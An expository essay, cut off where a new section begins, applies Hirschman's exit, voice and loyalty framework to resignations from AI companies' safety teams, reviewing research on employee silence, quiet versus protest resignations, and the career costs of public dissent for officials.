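# Exit versus voice: what it means when employees who disagree leave, and what their silence hides

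## What exit, voice and loyalty mean

Exit, voice and loyalty describe how people respond when they think an organization they belong to or deal with is getting worse. The economist Albert Hirschman set them out in his 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit is leaving the organization, or no longer dealing with it, out of dissatisfaction. Voice is any attempt to change what the organization does by telling it, or others, what is wrong. Loyalty is an attachment that makes a dissatisfied member slower to leave. Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, members and citizens. Management researchers later applied his scheme to employees, and scholars of politics have used it to study emigration and protest.

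Between 2024 and 2026, a number of people left the safety teams of AI developers, whose main work is reducing harm from a company's present or future systems. Some published their reasons. Others posted a few friendly lines or nothing, and outsiders had to guess whether they had lost an argument about safety or found a better job. People make the same guesses when a director leaves a company board or an official leaves a ministry. Hirschman's terms help separate the question of whether someone who quit was unhappy with the organization from the question of whether she had ever told it so, though they do not settle why she left.

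### Two ways to correct a failing organization

Hirschman wanted to know what makes firms, schools and governments recover when their performance slips. Economists' answer was exit. Customers who dislike a product buy another, revenue falls, and managers who notice look for the fault. Political scientists had studied voice, or speaking up, and tended to assume that people who stayed silent had acquiesced, when they might have left. According to the website Psych Safety's summary of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, each discipline had seen half of the picture.

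For a customer, exit is much easier than voice. Changing brands takes a minute and requires no conversation, while voice takes time and effort, and its success depends on how much influence the speaker has. Voice also has a free-rider problem, because everybody enjoys a reform, including people who did nothing to bring it about. In a follow-up paper first published in 1974 and also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) observed that people who seem apathetic are often strongly interested but hope someone else will do the work.

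Voice gives managers more information than exit does. When someone leaves silently, managers learn at most that something is wrong, but a person who complains can say what it is. Hirschman called the information from voice "rich and detailed" and contrasted it with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". His example was day care for small children, a service that people wanted before anyone knew much about how to provide it well. If a family leaves without explanation, the nursery's managers don't know whether the staff or the opening hours were the reason. They can learn what to improve only from parents who tell them, whether those parents stay or leave.

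Sometimes managers do not even learn that people are dissatisfied. If several suppliers are equally bad, dissatisfied customers move among them, and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Much the same happens when employers recruit one another's disappointed staff. Headcount holds steady, so managers have no reason to look for a fault.

Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first when it declines. His book grew out of a paragraph about the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. Competition didn't force the railways to improve, because the shippers who minded the bad service most, and who would have complained loudest, moved their goods to the lorries. Public money covered the railways' losses, so the missing revenue put little pressure on them either. Hirschman saw the same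 pattern in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones. Applied to a workplace, the claim would be that the people most troubled by a decline may be gone early, leaving behind colleagues who mind less or who have nowhere else to go. Managers may not regret this. As Psych Safety reports the argument, organizations find it easier to resist internal democracy when exit is easy, since anyone who dislikes the place is free to leave.

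Loyalty, for Hirschman, is an attachment to an organization that makes a member put off leaving. While she stays, she has a reason to speak, since she will have to live with the result. The delay matters most for the demanding members, who would otherwise leave before anyone heard from them. Loyalty helps only within limits, because a complaint from someone who could never bring herself to leave has no threat behind it. *Listen Closely*, a Public Books retrospective on Hirschman's book at fifty, remarks that he did not think much about loyalty and treated it as a default setting more than an active option. That seems right, since loyalty in the 1970 scheme mostly helps to explain why one unhappy member argues while another leaves.

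In the book, Hirschman had treated voice as a burden. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 persuaded him that people sometimes seek it out, because taking part in a cause can feel like the next best thing to winning it. He concluded that people are more likely to use voice when the public interest is at stake. Customers switch brands when they dislike the taste of a food, but they complain when it is a health hazard. Hirschman also pointed to investors such as the large private universities. Investors on Wall Street customarily sold their stock in a company if they disliked its management, but when the issue was pollution or racial discrimination, the universities and investors like them generally kept their shares and pressed for a change of policy.

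By that reasoning, members of a safety team should voice disagreement often, since they work on a public danger that nobody yet knows well how to reduce. A safety researcher's silent departure is therefore harder to explain than a salesman's, unless the researcher spoke up in private.

It is less certain how far this holds for employees. Hirschman argued from cases, among them the officials who stayed in the American government during the Vietnam War, and did not test his claims. Others have since built formal models and gathered data in several fields. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed that work in *Exit, voice and loyalty* and found the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was, which they attributed to the scheme being more complicated than it looks. Employment complicates it further, because an employee who leaves may give up her salary before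 she has found another, while a customer usually gives up little. Her manager also has authority over her, which a shop does not have over its customers, and may mistake a complaint for disloyalty.

### Neglect, and a second meaning of loyalty

Hirschman's scheme left out employees who stay but stop trying. Farrell (1983) added this response, called neglect, in *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction*. Farrell used multidimensional scaling, which turns judgments of how similar things are into distances on a map. The map's two dimensions were how active and how constructive a response is. In *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) presented the resulting grid and described the type of response in each corner.

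| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | Voice: raising problems with a supervisor, suggesting solutions, going to a union, whistleblowing | Exit: quitting, transferring, looking for another job, thinking about quitting |
| **Passive** | Loyalty: waiting and hoping for improvement, supporting the organization in public and private | Neglect: less interest and effort, lateness, absence, more errors |

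Rusbult and colleagues used "destructive" to mean destructive of the tie between employee and organization, and they allowed that an exit might do either party good. "Passive" likewise refers to a response's effect on the problem, so skipping work every other Friday counts as passive because it would not improve the job. Their exit category also includes people who only think about quitting, so a finding about "exit" in this research may rest partly on employees who never left.

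Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean a feeling, and his loyal members were often the ones who spoke up most. Rusbult and colleagues later used it to mean a behavior, waiting patiently and optimistically for things to improve, which they treated as an alternative to voice. An engineer who loves her company and sends its directors a critical memo every month is loyal in Hirschman's sense, but in the later sense she is using voice. When someone describes the staff who stayed after a wave of departures as loyal, those staff may be arguing hard in private, or they may be waiting for things to get better by themselves.

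Rusbult and colleagues also tested what leads people to each of the four responses. In one study, 128 psychology students read about an employee whose supervisor had begun to give arbitrary and inconsistent instructions. The researchers varied details such as how satisfying the job had been before the trouble started and how long the employee had held it. A survey of working people and a laboratory experiment followed. Across the three studies, people who had been satisfied with the job and had invested a lot in it leaned towards voice and loyalty, and away from exit and neglect. Good alternatives elsewhere encouraged voice as well as exit.

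That last result seems to conflict with Hirschman's worry that people who can leave easily will lose the skill of speaking up. Rusbult and colleagues explained it in terms of power. An employee with another job to go to can complain more safely because she can leave if the conversation goes badly, whereas a customer with another shop next door has little reason to complain at all. The finding suggests that AI researchers whom rival companies are keen to hire would be more likely than most employees to speak up as well as to leave. That inference is loose, since students imagining a job risk nothing by choosing the bold answer.

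"Quiet quitting", a phrase that spread on TikTok in 2022, resembles neglect. Magrizos, Aydinliyim and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven papers on it in *The Disquiet of Quiet Quitting* and found that researchers disagreed about whether it has to be deliberate and how much of the job it covers. But they shared the core idea that a quiet quitter does what the job formally requires and withholds the optional extra. This is milder than neglect in the 1988 grid, which includes lateness and absence, because Magrizos and colleagues treat those as something else. In *Expanding Our Understanding of Quiet Quitting*, Dilchert and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that includes pulling away from colleagues and guarding the boundary between work and private life, though someone who won't answer email at midnight may have no complaint about the company.

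Under all these definitions, a quiet quitter is still employed. A quiet resignation, by contrast, means leaving the job without publicly explaining why.

### Quiet, explained and protest resignations

Ines, an invented employee, tests AI models for dangerous behaviour at a company that sells them. She has come to think that her managers cut the tests short to meet launch dates. As long as she stays, outsiders see almost nothing of how she responds. She may be writing memos to the head of research, waiting for a new manager she trusts, or running the tests by rote and going home at five, but her public profile would look the same in each case.

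Suppose Ines leaves, and in her last post she thanks her colleagues and says she is excited about what comes next. This is a quiet resignation, in which the person leaving gives the public no reasons, or only courtesies. An outsider learns her name, her job and the date she left, and perhaps later her new employer. A colleague who left the same week because of a long commute could have posted the same words. The post also does not show whether Ines fought over the tests inside the company for a year or never mentioned them to anyone.

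She could instead write that she is leaving to do safety research at a university, where she can publish everything she finds. That would be an explained resignation, in which the person leaving publicly gives reasons, with or without criticizing the employer. An outsider could then check at least whether she joins the university, but not whether she has given her full reasons. She may simply want to publish, or she may be politely saying that the company held back her results.

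In a protest resignation, an employee leaves and openly criticizes the organization under her own name. Ines writes that the company released a model in March with half of the planned tests unfinished, and that she had warned two executives. A protest resignation is also an explained one, but it gives outsiders much more to investigate. A journalist can put the charge to the company, ask other staff about it and compare it with any test results the company published. Readers also know who is speaking and can ask what she stands to gain or lose. She may still be wrong, because she knew the tests only from her own work and the executives may have had evidence that never reached her.

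These labels can change after the resignation. If Ines says nothing in June but publishes an essay about the tests in November, her quiet resignation becomes a protest resignation, and any count of silent leavers made over the summer has to be corrected. If she instead describes the tests to a reporter who agrees not to name her, she has used voice, but her resignation stays quiet because the public cannot connect the criticism with her departure.

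Protest resignations also show that exit and voice can work together. Hirschman's book mostly treats them as opposed, because each departure removes a potential critic. In a 1993 article on the end of East Germany, he acknowledged a case where exit encouraged voice. As more and more people left the country in 1989, those who wanted to stay went into the streets to demand change. A resignation letter that colleagues read and pass around might have a similar effect inside a company, though its writer can no longer take part in the meetings where decisions are made.

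An outsider who hears that Ines has left therefore needs to find out whether she objected before leaving, whether there is any record of it, and, if she is silent now, what might be keeping her silent. The outsider also needs to know whether an unusual number of people have left or the count fits normal turnover, the share of comparable staff who would leave in such a period without any special cause. Only then does it make sense to ask how far an unexplained departure should change anyone's opinion of the company. If Ines did give reasons, the outsider has to judge which of them she was in a position to know and which are supported by other evidence. The remaining questions are whether she would have achieved more by staying to argue, leaving quietly or leaving in public, and what a company or a legislature could do to get the next person in her position to state their reasons.

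## Finding out whether people objected before they left

When someone leaves a safety team, the first question is whether she had objected inside the organization. If she had, her managers knew about the problem and either decided against her or never answered, and a journalist or a regulator can ask them why. If she hadn't, they may have learned of her unhappiness from her resignation letter, or never learned of it. Her departure will also change the company's meetings if she was its most persistent critic, but may change very little if she kept her doubts to herself.

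The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 to Hirschman's treatment of exit and voice as alternatives, arguing that leaving and speaking are two separate decisions. Casal (1992) took this criticism as a starting point in *Antecedents of employee responses to organizational wrongdoing*. An employee can stay and say nothing, stay and object, leave quietly, or leave and object. If she objects, she also has to choose between telling people inside the organization and telling outsiders such as regulators or the press.

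### How often employees keep a concern to themselves

Employees often hold back concerns at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about problems they had or had not raised with their bosses. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not. The rest said they could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects. Most of this group could discuss a particular task or project but not a wider concern about the organization.

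The 85% figure is easy to misuse because it covers anyone who had ever held back, including people who once kept quiet about their pay but spoke up about everything else. Only 20% of the interviewees mentioned an ethical or fairness issue they felt unable to raise, while 37.5% mentioned the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. The sample was also small and young. The researchers recruited interviewees from part-time MBA classes, offered them a raffle ticket for a restaurant voucher, and relied on their memories. Milliken and colleagues thought that self-image would, if anything, have lowered the figure, since MBA students probably like to see themselves as people who speak up.

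Of the 34 who had held back, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were just as uneasy about raising it. One woman at an internet consulting firm recalled that everybody knew there was a problem but nobody spoke up, and that a lot of people quit because they didn't think speaking would make a difference. To an outsider, those people would have looked like a group that had lost an argument, but by her account nobody had raised the problem. Milliken and colleagues also cite Withey and Cooper (1989), *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, to support the claims that dissatisfied employees often choose something other than voice and that people are more likely to speak when they expect the problem to be put right.

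Rank also affects whether people speak up. About a third of the interviewees attributed their silence to inexperience, short tenure or a low position. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three further studies, by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, in which a sense of powerlessness was a key reason for silence. The studies were a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that a head of research objected before leaving than to assume the same of an engineer in her second year.

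Whether people object also depends on their job. Casal and Bogui (2008), in *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, surveyed 330 management accountants about how they would respond to wrongdoing by their employer. Those who saw reporting it as part of their role were more inclined to report, whether they meant to stay or leave. AI companies pay safety staff to find problems, so they should be more likely to have objected than Milliken's MBA students were. The analogy is loose, because reasonable people can disagree about how much testing a model needs without seeing any wrongdoing.

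### Fear of punishment and the belief that speaking is useless

An employee may keep quiet because she expects to suffer for speaking up, or because she expects nothing to change. If she is afraid, she may still think her managers would act on her objection if it reached them, perhaps through an anonymous channel. An employee who thinks speaking up is futile has given up on her managers and has less reason to stay.

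Among the 40 interviewees, ten mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, a difference too small to mean anything. But people also feared social consequences. Twelve worried about being labeled a troublemaker or complainer, and eleven about damaging a relationship they depended on. Milliken and colleagues suggest that coworkers might start to hear a labeled employee's ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble and stop inviting her to discussions, and that without their help she would do her job less well. One woman in financial services said that many people who get these labels leave because the work stops being fun. If these social consequences count as punishment, fear was a more common reason for silence than futility.

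Larger studies suggest that the two beliefs affect different behaviors. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, so how much someone speaks up accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much she holds back. A person can, for example, raise a dozen small matters in a month and keep quiet about the one that worries her most. Voice depended more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking makes a difference, while silence depended more on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished or humiliated. A second study, which surveyed people repeatedly over six months, found the same pattern. *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar division across 168 samples and 63,134 employees.

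Fewer studies compare the two beliefs as causes of leaving. The accountants whom Casal and Bogui surveyed had stronger intentions to leave when the wrongdoing was more serious and when they expected more retaliation for reporting it. Their intentions were weaker when they expected reporting to work. Casal's earlier dissertation comes closer to ranking the two beliefs. It used a postal survey answered by 613 private-sector accountants, 240 of whom knew of fraud in their own organizations. Among those 240, the expected effectiveness and the expected drawbacks of reporting both influenced decisions to report or leave, but effectiveness mattered more. Only one in five of the accountants who received the survey returned it, and those with strong feelings about fraud may have been more likely to reply.

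*Do Not Make Employees Futile* (2026) uses data from 241 employees in the United Kingdom to study acquiescent silence, the silence of people who see no point in speaking. It examines whether such silence increases their intention to quit through gossip about supervisors and emotional exhaustion. Exhaustion is a plausible link. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a pattern of more silence and less voice. This correlation does not show which comes first, and exhausted people may stay silent because they lack the energy to argue.

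On this evidence, believing that speaking up is futile probably predicts leaving better than fear does, while fear is probably the better predictor of silence. The claim about leaving relies heavily on Casal's study of accountants, though a restaurant study that counted actual departures also supports it.

### Whether leavers lost the argument or never made it

When many employees leave, outsiders tend to assume either that they argued and lost before leaving, or that they left without objecting.

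In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) collected data from 136 restaurants in two periods and compared how much each restaurant's staff spoke up with how many of them left. The relationship depended on three features of management: how open the management team was to change, how much the manager took part in decisions, and how much access the manager had to resources. Restaurants where staff spoke up more had higher turnover when any of these was low, and lower turnover when it was high.

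The likely explanation is that staff learn speaking up is useless when their manager can't or won't act. Goodwill may not be enough, because two of the three characteristics concern what a manager can do. A head of safety who agrees with every memo but has no say over launch dates could therefore lose staff as fast as one who ignores the memos.

But McClean and colleagues measured whole restaurants, so the people who left may not have been the people who spoke up. A waiter might resign after watching a colleague's complaint go nowhere, without having complained himself. Several of Milliken's interviewees had learned from other people's experience. One knew that a co-worker had raised an issue with the boss and been told "you got what you deserved", and she concluded that she would get nowhere either.

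*Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) supports the second reading. It examined employees' psychological attachment to their organization and detachment from it. Detachment was measured as the intention to leave, according to a summary on the blog From the pages, *Psychological detachment and voice* (2012). Employees who felt detached spoke up less to their superiors, and detachment helped explain why people with abusive bosses, or a poor relationship with their boss, spoke up less. Emotional commitment to the organization did not predict voice. That result fits poorly with Hirschman's idea that attachment makes people speak, and it suggests that someone about to resign may have been quiet for some time.

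The same person can speak up more at one stage of thinking about leaving and less at another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt or apathy?*, surveyed 271 employees and 95 of their supervisors in Chinese companies. They first measured the employees' intention to leave, then their guilt and apathy, and finally asked the supervisors how much each employee spoke up. Employees felt guiltier and spoke up more as their intention to leave rose from low to moderate, but became apathetic and spoke up less as it rose from moderate to high.

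Suppose Ines, the invented tester of AI models, begins to think about leaving in January. She feels she owes her colleagues one more attempt, so she writes two memos about the shortened tests. Nothing happens, and by May she has stopped trying. A colleague who joined in June would honestly report that Ines never complained. This sequence is an inference from Wang and colleagues' curve, because they compared different people rather than following anyone from first doubt to last day. In a real case like hers, a man who worked in information systems told Milliken and colleagues that he had raised a concern about some policies and been told to shut up. Because he couldn't risk losing his job, he became detached and turned into a "yes man". Someone who met him after that would probably have assumed he had never objected.

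An experiment gives the best evidence that some people leave because nobody has asked them what is wrong. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham randomly chose workers in Indian garment factories to fill in an anonymous survey about their job conditions, supervisors and satisfaction, just after a pay rise that had disappointed the staff. Turnover and absence fell among those workers compared with the rest. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, reports that the survey cut the probability of quitting by about 20% and had the greatest effect on the most disappointed workers.

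Because the survey's recipients were chosen at random, differences in pay or temperament are unlikely to explain the result. The result does not show whether people had kept quiet because they were afraid or because they thought speaking up was futile, since an anonymous survey makes speaking safer and may also raise hopes that somebody will act. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from telling an executive to delay a product.

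Comparisons without random assignment give mixed results. *Voice Effects of Public Sector Unions on Turnover* found that teachers in New York State were less likely to leave school districts with stronger grievance procedures. But Delery, Gupta and colleagues, in *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, found no separate effect of voice at trucking companies. Unionized companies had stronger complaint procedures and lower quit rates. Once the researchers accounted for pay and benefits, the link between unions and quitting was no longer statistically significant, and the complaint procedures did not help explain quit rates any further, so drivers may have stayed because the job paid well.

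Neither reading holds as a general rule. If a team's managers lacked the power or the will to act, it is more likely that someone argued for a change and failed, but an outsider still has to find out who. Silence in the last few months before a resignation is weak evidence that the person never objected.

### What surveys of intention to quit miss

Much of this research measured whether people intended to leave, not whether they left. Casal's accountants and the employees in the British and Chinese studies reported intentions, and Rusbult and colleagues counted thinking about quitting as a form of exit. In *Psychological safety and turnover intentions in public organisations in Hanoi, Vietnam*, Duong and Le (2025) found that voice fully accounted for the link between psychological safety and the intention to leave. This helps explain what these employees want to do, but some who want to leave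 will stay for years because they have a mortgage or can find nothing better.

Other people leave without having planned to. Maertz and Campion, in *Profiles in Quitting*, studied 159 people who had left their jobs and sorted them by how and why they had decided to leave. Those who quit with no other job to go to felt more negative than the others, which suggested that some had quit on impulse. A questionnaire six months earlier might have recorded these impulsive quitters as content. Anyone who resigns in anger after one bad meeting may have left no record of objections, even if the meeting was about something serious.

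Surveys of intention are also less reliable when the same person answers every question at one sitting. An employee who has had a bad week may tick both "nobody listens" and "I want to leave", and the two answers will then correlate whether or not one causes the other. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by spacing out their surveys and asking supervisors about voice. But a survey of current staff can't reach people who have already left, and by Hirschman's reasoning the early leavers include those who minded most.

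Colleagues may notice things that a questionnaire misses. Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom asked people who had quit, and their managers, what the leavers had done beforehand, and used the answers to build a measure of "pre-quitting behaviors". Scores on this measure predicted who would later leave voluntarily, beyond what the usual predictors could. But these behaviors are signs that someone is about to leave, and a person can show all of them without ever having said what was wrong.

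Counts of real departures can also miss people who objected, because an employee who argues may be fired before she decides to quit, and a study limited to voluntary turnover leaves her out. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* treats involuntary turnover, along with performance ratings, as an outcome of voice that managers control. The studies of restaurants, garment workers, teachers and truckers looked at real departures, but they compared workplaces or groups of workers. An outsider can't take from them a percentage of leavers who objected first and apply it to a new case.

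### Traces of an earlier objection

Finding out whether a particular person objected therefore requires evidence about that person. The best evidence is usually a dated memo or email, because she wrote it before anyone had a reason to tell a story about her departure. But it may understate what she thought. Milliken and colleagues describe several studies in which subordinates toned down bad news to their superiors, and their own interviewees often felt able to discuss a task but not the direction of the organization. Ines might write a memo asking for two more weeks to finish the tests without mentioning that she considers the company reckless, and a reader who expected an open protest would miss her objection.

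Refused requests for more staff, more computing time or a later launch can also be evidence that an employee objected. A written refusal shows that managers heard her request and made a decision. But managers routinely turn down budget requests, and most of those have nothing to do with dissent. A refused request looks more like an objection if she gave the danger as her reason, or if she took it to someone more senior after the first refusal.

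Testimony can reveal silence as well as objection. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, raised her concerns about the company with her bosses and later testified to "a culture of intimidation" in which many people knew that its finances were shaky but nobody felt confident enough to say so. If she was right, employees with the same doubts could have left without ever raising them, and anyone who assumed they had argued and lost would have been wrong. Her testimony is weaker evidence of her colleagues' silence than of her own objections, because some of them could have complained in private without her knowledge.

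Colleagues can describe conversations that nobody wrote down, and their accounts are stronger evidence when several people separately name the same meeting. But colleagues can also mislead without meaning to. Most of the silent employees in the interviews thought their colleagues shared their concern, sometimes because those colleagues had told them so privately, while senior managers heard nothing. "She complained about it constantly" may mean that she complained only to coworkers, so it helps to ask whom she told, when, and what answer she got.

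People who leave may also give their own accounts. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders. Such accounts can supply dates and names for others to check. But people who have resigned have the same motive as the MBA students to remember themselves as outspoken, so a memo from the time should count for more than a recollection. Exit interviews take place after the decision to leave, and the employer usually keeps the notes.

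An outsider looking for evidence that someone objected will often find none. How much this shows depends on who has looked and where. Few people outside a private company ever see its internal email, so if a junior researcher left no public record of objecting, that is almost no evidence that she kept quiet. If investigators had read two years of her messages to her managers and found no mention of the problem, they could reasonably conclude that she had probably never raised it in writing.

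## Working out why a departing employee says nothing

An employee who leaves without saying anything in public may have no complaint. If she does have one, she may keep it to herself to be polite, to protect her colleagues, or to avoid looking difficult to her next employer. Her work may be secret. She may have signed a contract not to criticize the company, or stand to lose money if she does. Or she may think nobody would act on what she said. Outsiders can seldom tell which of these reasons applies, but each should have a different effect on where she goes next, whom she talks to, and whether and when she starts to speak.

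### No complaint, or a polite silence

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical tester of AI models, leaves for a university post she has wanted for years and has no quarrel with her employer. Her new job would probably begin soon after the old one ended and look like a sensible next step. She might recommend the company to a friend, and five years later she would still give the same reason for leaving.

Employees who leave for a good job may also have been unhappy in the old one, so the new job is weak evidence of why they left. Greg Rosen led the section of the US Justice Department that prosecuted the Capitol rioters of January 2021, and in June 2025 he left for a private law firm. Prosecutors often make that move, but Rosen also told CBS News that the president's pardons of the rioters still shocked the investigators, according to Revolving Door Project's *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own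 Civil Service Jobs* (2026), a running list of resignations by American officials. If he had turned down the interview, the new job would have seemed enough to explain his departure.

Research on ordinary resignations suggests that employees often give no reason for leaving. In *Saying Goodbye*, Klotz and Bolino (2016) report four studies of how people quit. They sorted accounts from MBA students who had recently resigned into seven styles, then checked the styles against what supervisors remembered. Fradera (2016), in *Bridge Burning and the six other ways to quit your job*, gives the share of each style. Some 31% of employees resigned "by the book", giving normal notice and telling their supervisor why they were leaving. Another 29% gave "perfunctory" resignations, with notice but no reason. A further 10% "burned their bridges", 9% avoided their boss by going through the personnel department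 or sending a message at the weekend, 9% left with warm thanks, 8% had kept their boss informed all along, and 4% quit on impulse.

Nearly three in ten departing employees gave no reason even to their own manager. The share who explain themselves publicly must be far smaller, since few employees have a public audience. An outsider should therefore expect most farewell posts to give no reasons, whether or not the writer was content.

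In the same research, people who burned bridges or quit on impulse reported more abuse from their supervisors, and felt less fairly treated, than those who left more gracefully. Some of the worst-treated employees are therefore the loudest when they leave, at least towards the boss, rather than the quietest.

But courtesy can hide a real disagreement, and it has practical advantages. Klotz and Bolino asked nearly 500 people with experience of receiving resignations to imagine a subordinate resigning in one of the seven styles. According to Oregon State University, where Klotz worked, the participants disliked perfunctory resignations about as much as openly hostile ones, apparently because the employee gave no reason. An employee who wants a good reference therefore does best to explain her reasons to her manager and stay gracious in public. If she is quiet out of courtesy, her manager and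 close colleagues probably know her reasons, and she will probably answer a direct question more frankly than she did in her farewell message.

Brian Morrissey, the top lawyer at the US Treasury, resigned in May 2026, hours after the administration announced a $1.8 billion fund that could pay the president's political allies. People familiar with his resignation letter told the *New York Times* that he wrote that he was grateful to have worked for the president and the treasury secretary. He did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The timing suggests that he objected to the fund, but he could have written the same thanks if he had already planned to leave that week.

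### Protecting colleagues and the institution

A public attack on an employer often harms the people who stay behind. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), a diplomat who resigned over government policy describes months of worry, including about whether resigning lets down colleagues and institutions and whether an official who speaks out breaks a pledge of impartial service. A safety researcher has made no such pledge, but she may worry about her team too. If she accuses the company of recklessness, executives may stop inviting her former colleagues to meetings, and good candidates may turn down jobs on the team.

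Someone who stays silent out of concern for her former colleagues would probably remain close to them, perhaps still writing papers with them. She might argue for stricter rules across the whole industry without mentioning her old employer. She should also become freer to speak as her friends leave. If the entire team has gone and she still says nothing, concern for colleagues no longer explains much of her silence.

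Someone who leaves without public criticism may still oppose a policy in private. Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976), a critique of a study of protest resignations, gives two American examples. Dean Acheson left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy. He told the president how sharply he disagreed but did not think he had the right to cripple the policy by starting a sensational public debate. Thomas Jefferson resigned from George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without openly criticizing the president, because he feared for the young government. But he had already privately encouraged James Madison to attack the administration's neutrality policy in print. Jefferson then spent two quiet years at Monticello, and in 1794 he would have looked as if he had lost interest in politics, but he returned to lead the opposition party in the election of 1796.

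### Whether protest costs officials their careers

Concern for one's career is the reason for silence with the most data behind it, and much of that data comes from Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They wrote the book after Vietnam and Watergate, when many American officials had disagreed with a president but few had said so as they left. They surveyed officials who had resigned in the twentieth century in the United States and Britain. They counted a resignation as a protest if, between six months before it and two years after, the official had criticized the government in a way that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". Shapiro reports their findings.

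| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |
| Protesters who returned to government at all | 11.8% | not reported |
| Quiet resigners who returned to government at all | 35.8% | not reported |

American officials who left quietly were three times as likely to return to government as those who had protested, and almost seven times as likely to return at the same rank or higher. Weisband and Franck blamed a Washington ethic of "team play", under which public dissent counts as betrayal. They concluded that people who follow their conscience are likely to face "ostracism, rather than respectability" (quoted in Davis, 2017). Davis, a law professor, wrote *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* days after the president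 fired the acting attorney general for opposing his travel ban. Drawing on Weisband and Franck's book, he advised officials to argue in private and, if they must resign, to give bland reasons such as health or family.

Weisband and Franck attributed the British figures to the way Britain forms its governments. A British minister normally sits in Parliament and, as the Institute for Government notes, keeps that seat after leaving office. She still has a job, constituents and a place to explain herself. An American cabinet secretary cannot sit in Congress, so she loses her platform along with her post. Weisband and Franck also thought British cabinets spread responsibility more widely, which encourages ministers to think for themselves. They wanted to amend the American constitution so that members of Congress would fill the cabinet while keeping their seats.

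The groups behind these percentages may have been small. The smallest number of American protesters that fits both 3% and 11.8% is 34, of whom four returned, one of them to an equal post. If those were the real numbers, one more such appointment would have doubled the 3%. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the American gap. If the 34 protesters had the same chances as the quiet resigners, about seven would have regained their rank, and one or none would do so only about once in 200 tries. The British percentages fit a group of 78 resigners, 42 of whom went public. In a group of that size, the quiet resigners would have been ahead if two more of them had made successful comebacks, so the British figures are no evidence that protest helps a career.

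Even if the gap in return rates is not due to luck, it may have causes other than protest. Shapiro pointed out that a protester might have failed to return because another party took power, or because he was too disillusioned to want a post. A quiet resigner might have tired of Washington. The figures do not separate the effect of protest from these other causes. Officials who hope to come back also have the most reason to keep quiet, so quiet resigners might return more often even if nobody punished the protesters.

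Shapiro also objected that Weisband and Franck treated protest as a sign of conscience and silence as a sign of ambition or weakness. They praised Harold Ickes for leaving Harry Truman's cabinet on moral grounds and argued that he was too old to have been thinking of the presidency. But in Truman's account, Ickes had "resigned" from Roosevelt's cabinet whenever he failed to get his way, and he badly wanted to be president. Shapiro allowed that this account might be self-serving.

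He told a similar story about Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson had spent the previous week trying to get Cox to accept compromises that would have limited the investigation. Robert Bork, who did fire Cox, also opposed the firing, but he stayed because he thought another resignation would cripple the Justice Department. Shapiro argues that Bork may have lost a seat on the Supreme Court as a result.

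Shapiro called the comparison with Britain "virtually meaningless". The opposition in a parliamentary system has few other ways to get inside information, so a dissident minister is useful to it in a way that an American official is not. The table partly supports him. Officials who resigned quietly regained their rank about twice as often in Britain as in America, so a good part of the British advantage is unrelated to protest.

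The survey supports some specific conclusions despite these problems, although Shapiro thought it supported none. The number of people who protested does not depend on why they did it. By the same definition, fewer than one in ten American resigners protested, against more than half in Britain, and the American protesters seldom came back. This helps explain silence, because an official who can think of almost nobody who protested and returned has a reason to keep quiet, even if those people stayed away for their own reasons. The survey does not show that protest itself ended American careers or advanced British ones. Dowding and Kang (1998), in *Ministerial Resignations 1945–97*, later gathered data on British ministers who did not resign as well as those who did. Any claim about what makes ministers go requires that sort of comparison.

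Someone who keeps quiet because she worries about future jobs should worry less once her job is safe. She may speak after she gets a permanent post, changes fields or retires, and until then she may talk to reporters only anonymously. People who can support themselves without their old network should be more outspoken from the start. AI safety researchers are probably between the American secretary and the British minister in this respect. They can move to a university or a non-profit, but few companies train the most advanced models, and a manager at one of them may wonder what someone who criticized a competitor would later write about her own company.

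### Counting protest resignations since 2017

Weisband and Franck thought protest resignations were becoming rarer in the United States. Two recent counts suggest the opposite, though neither can establish it.

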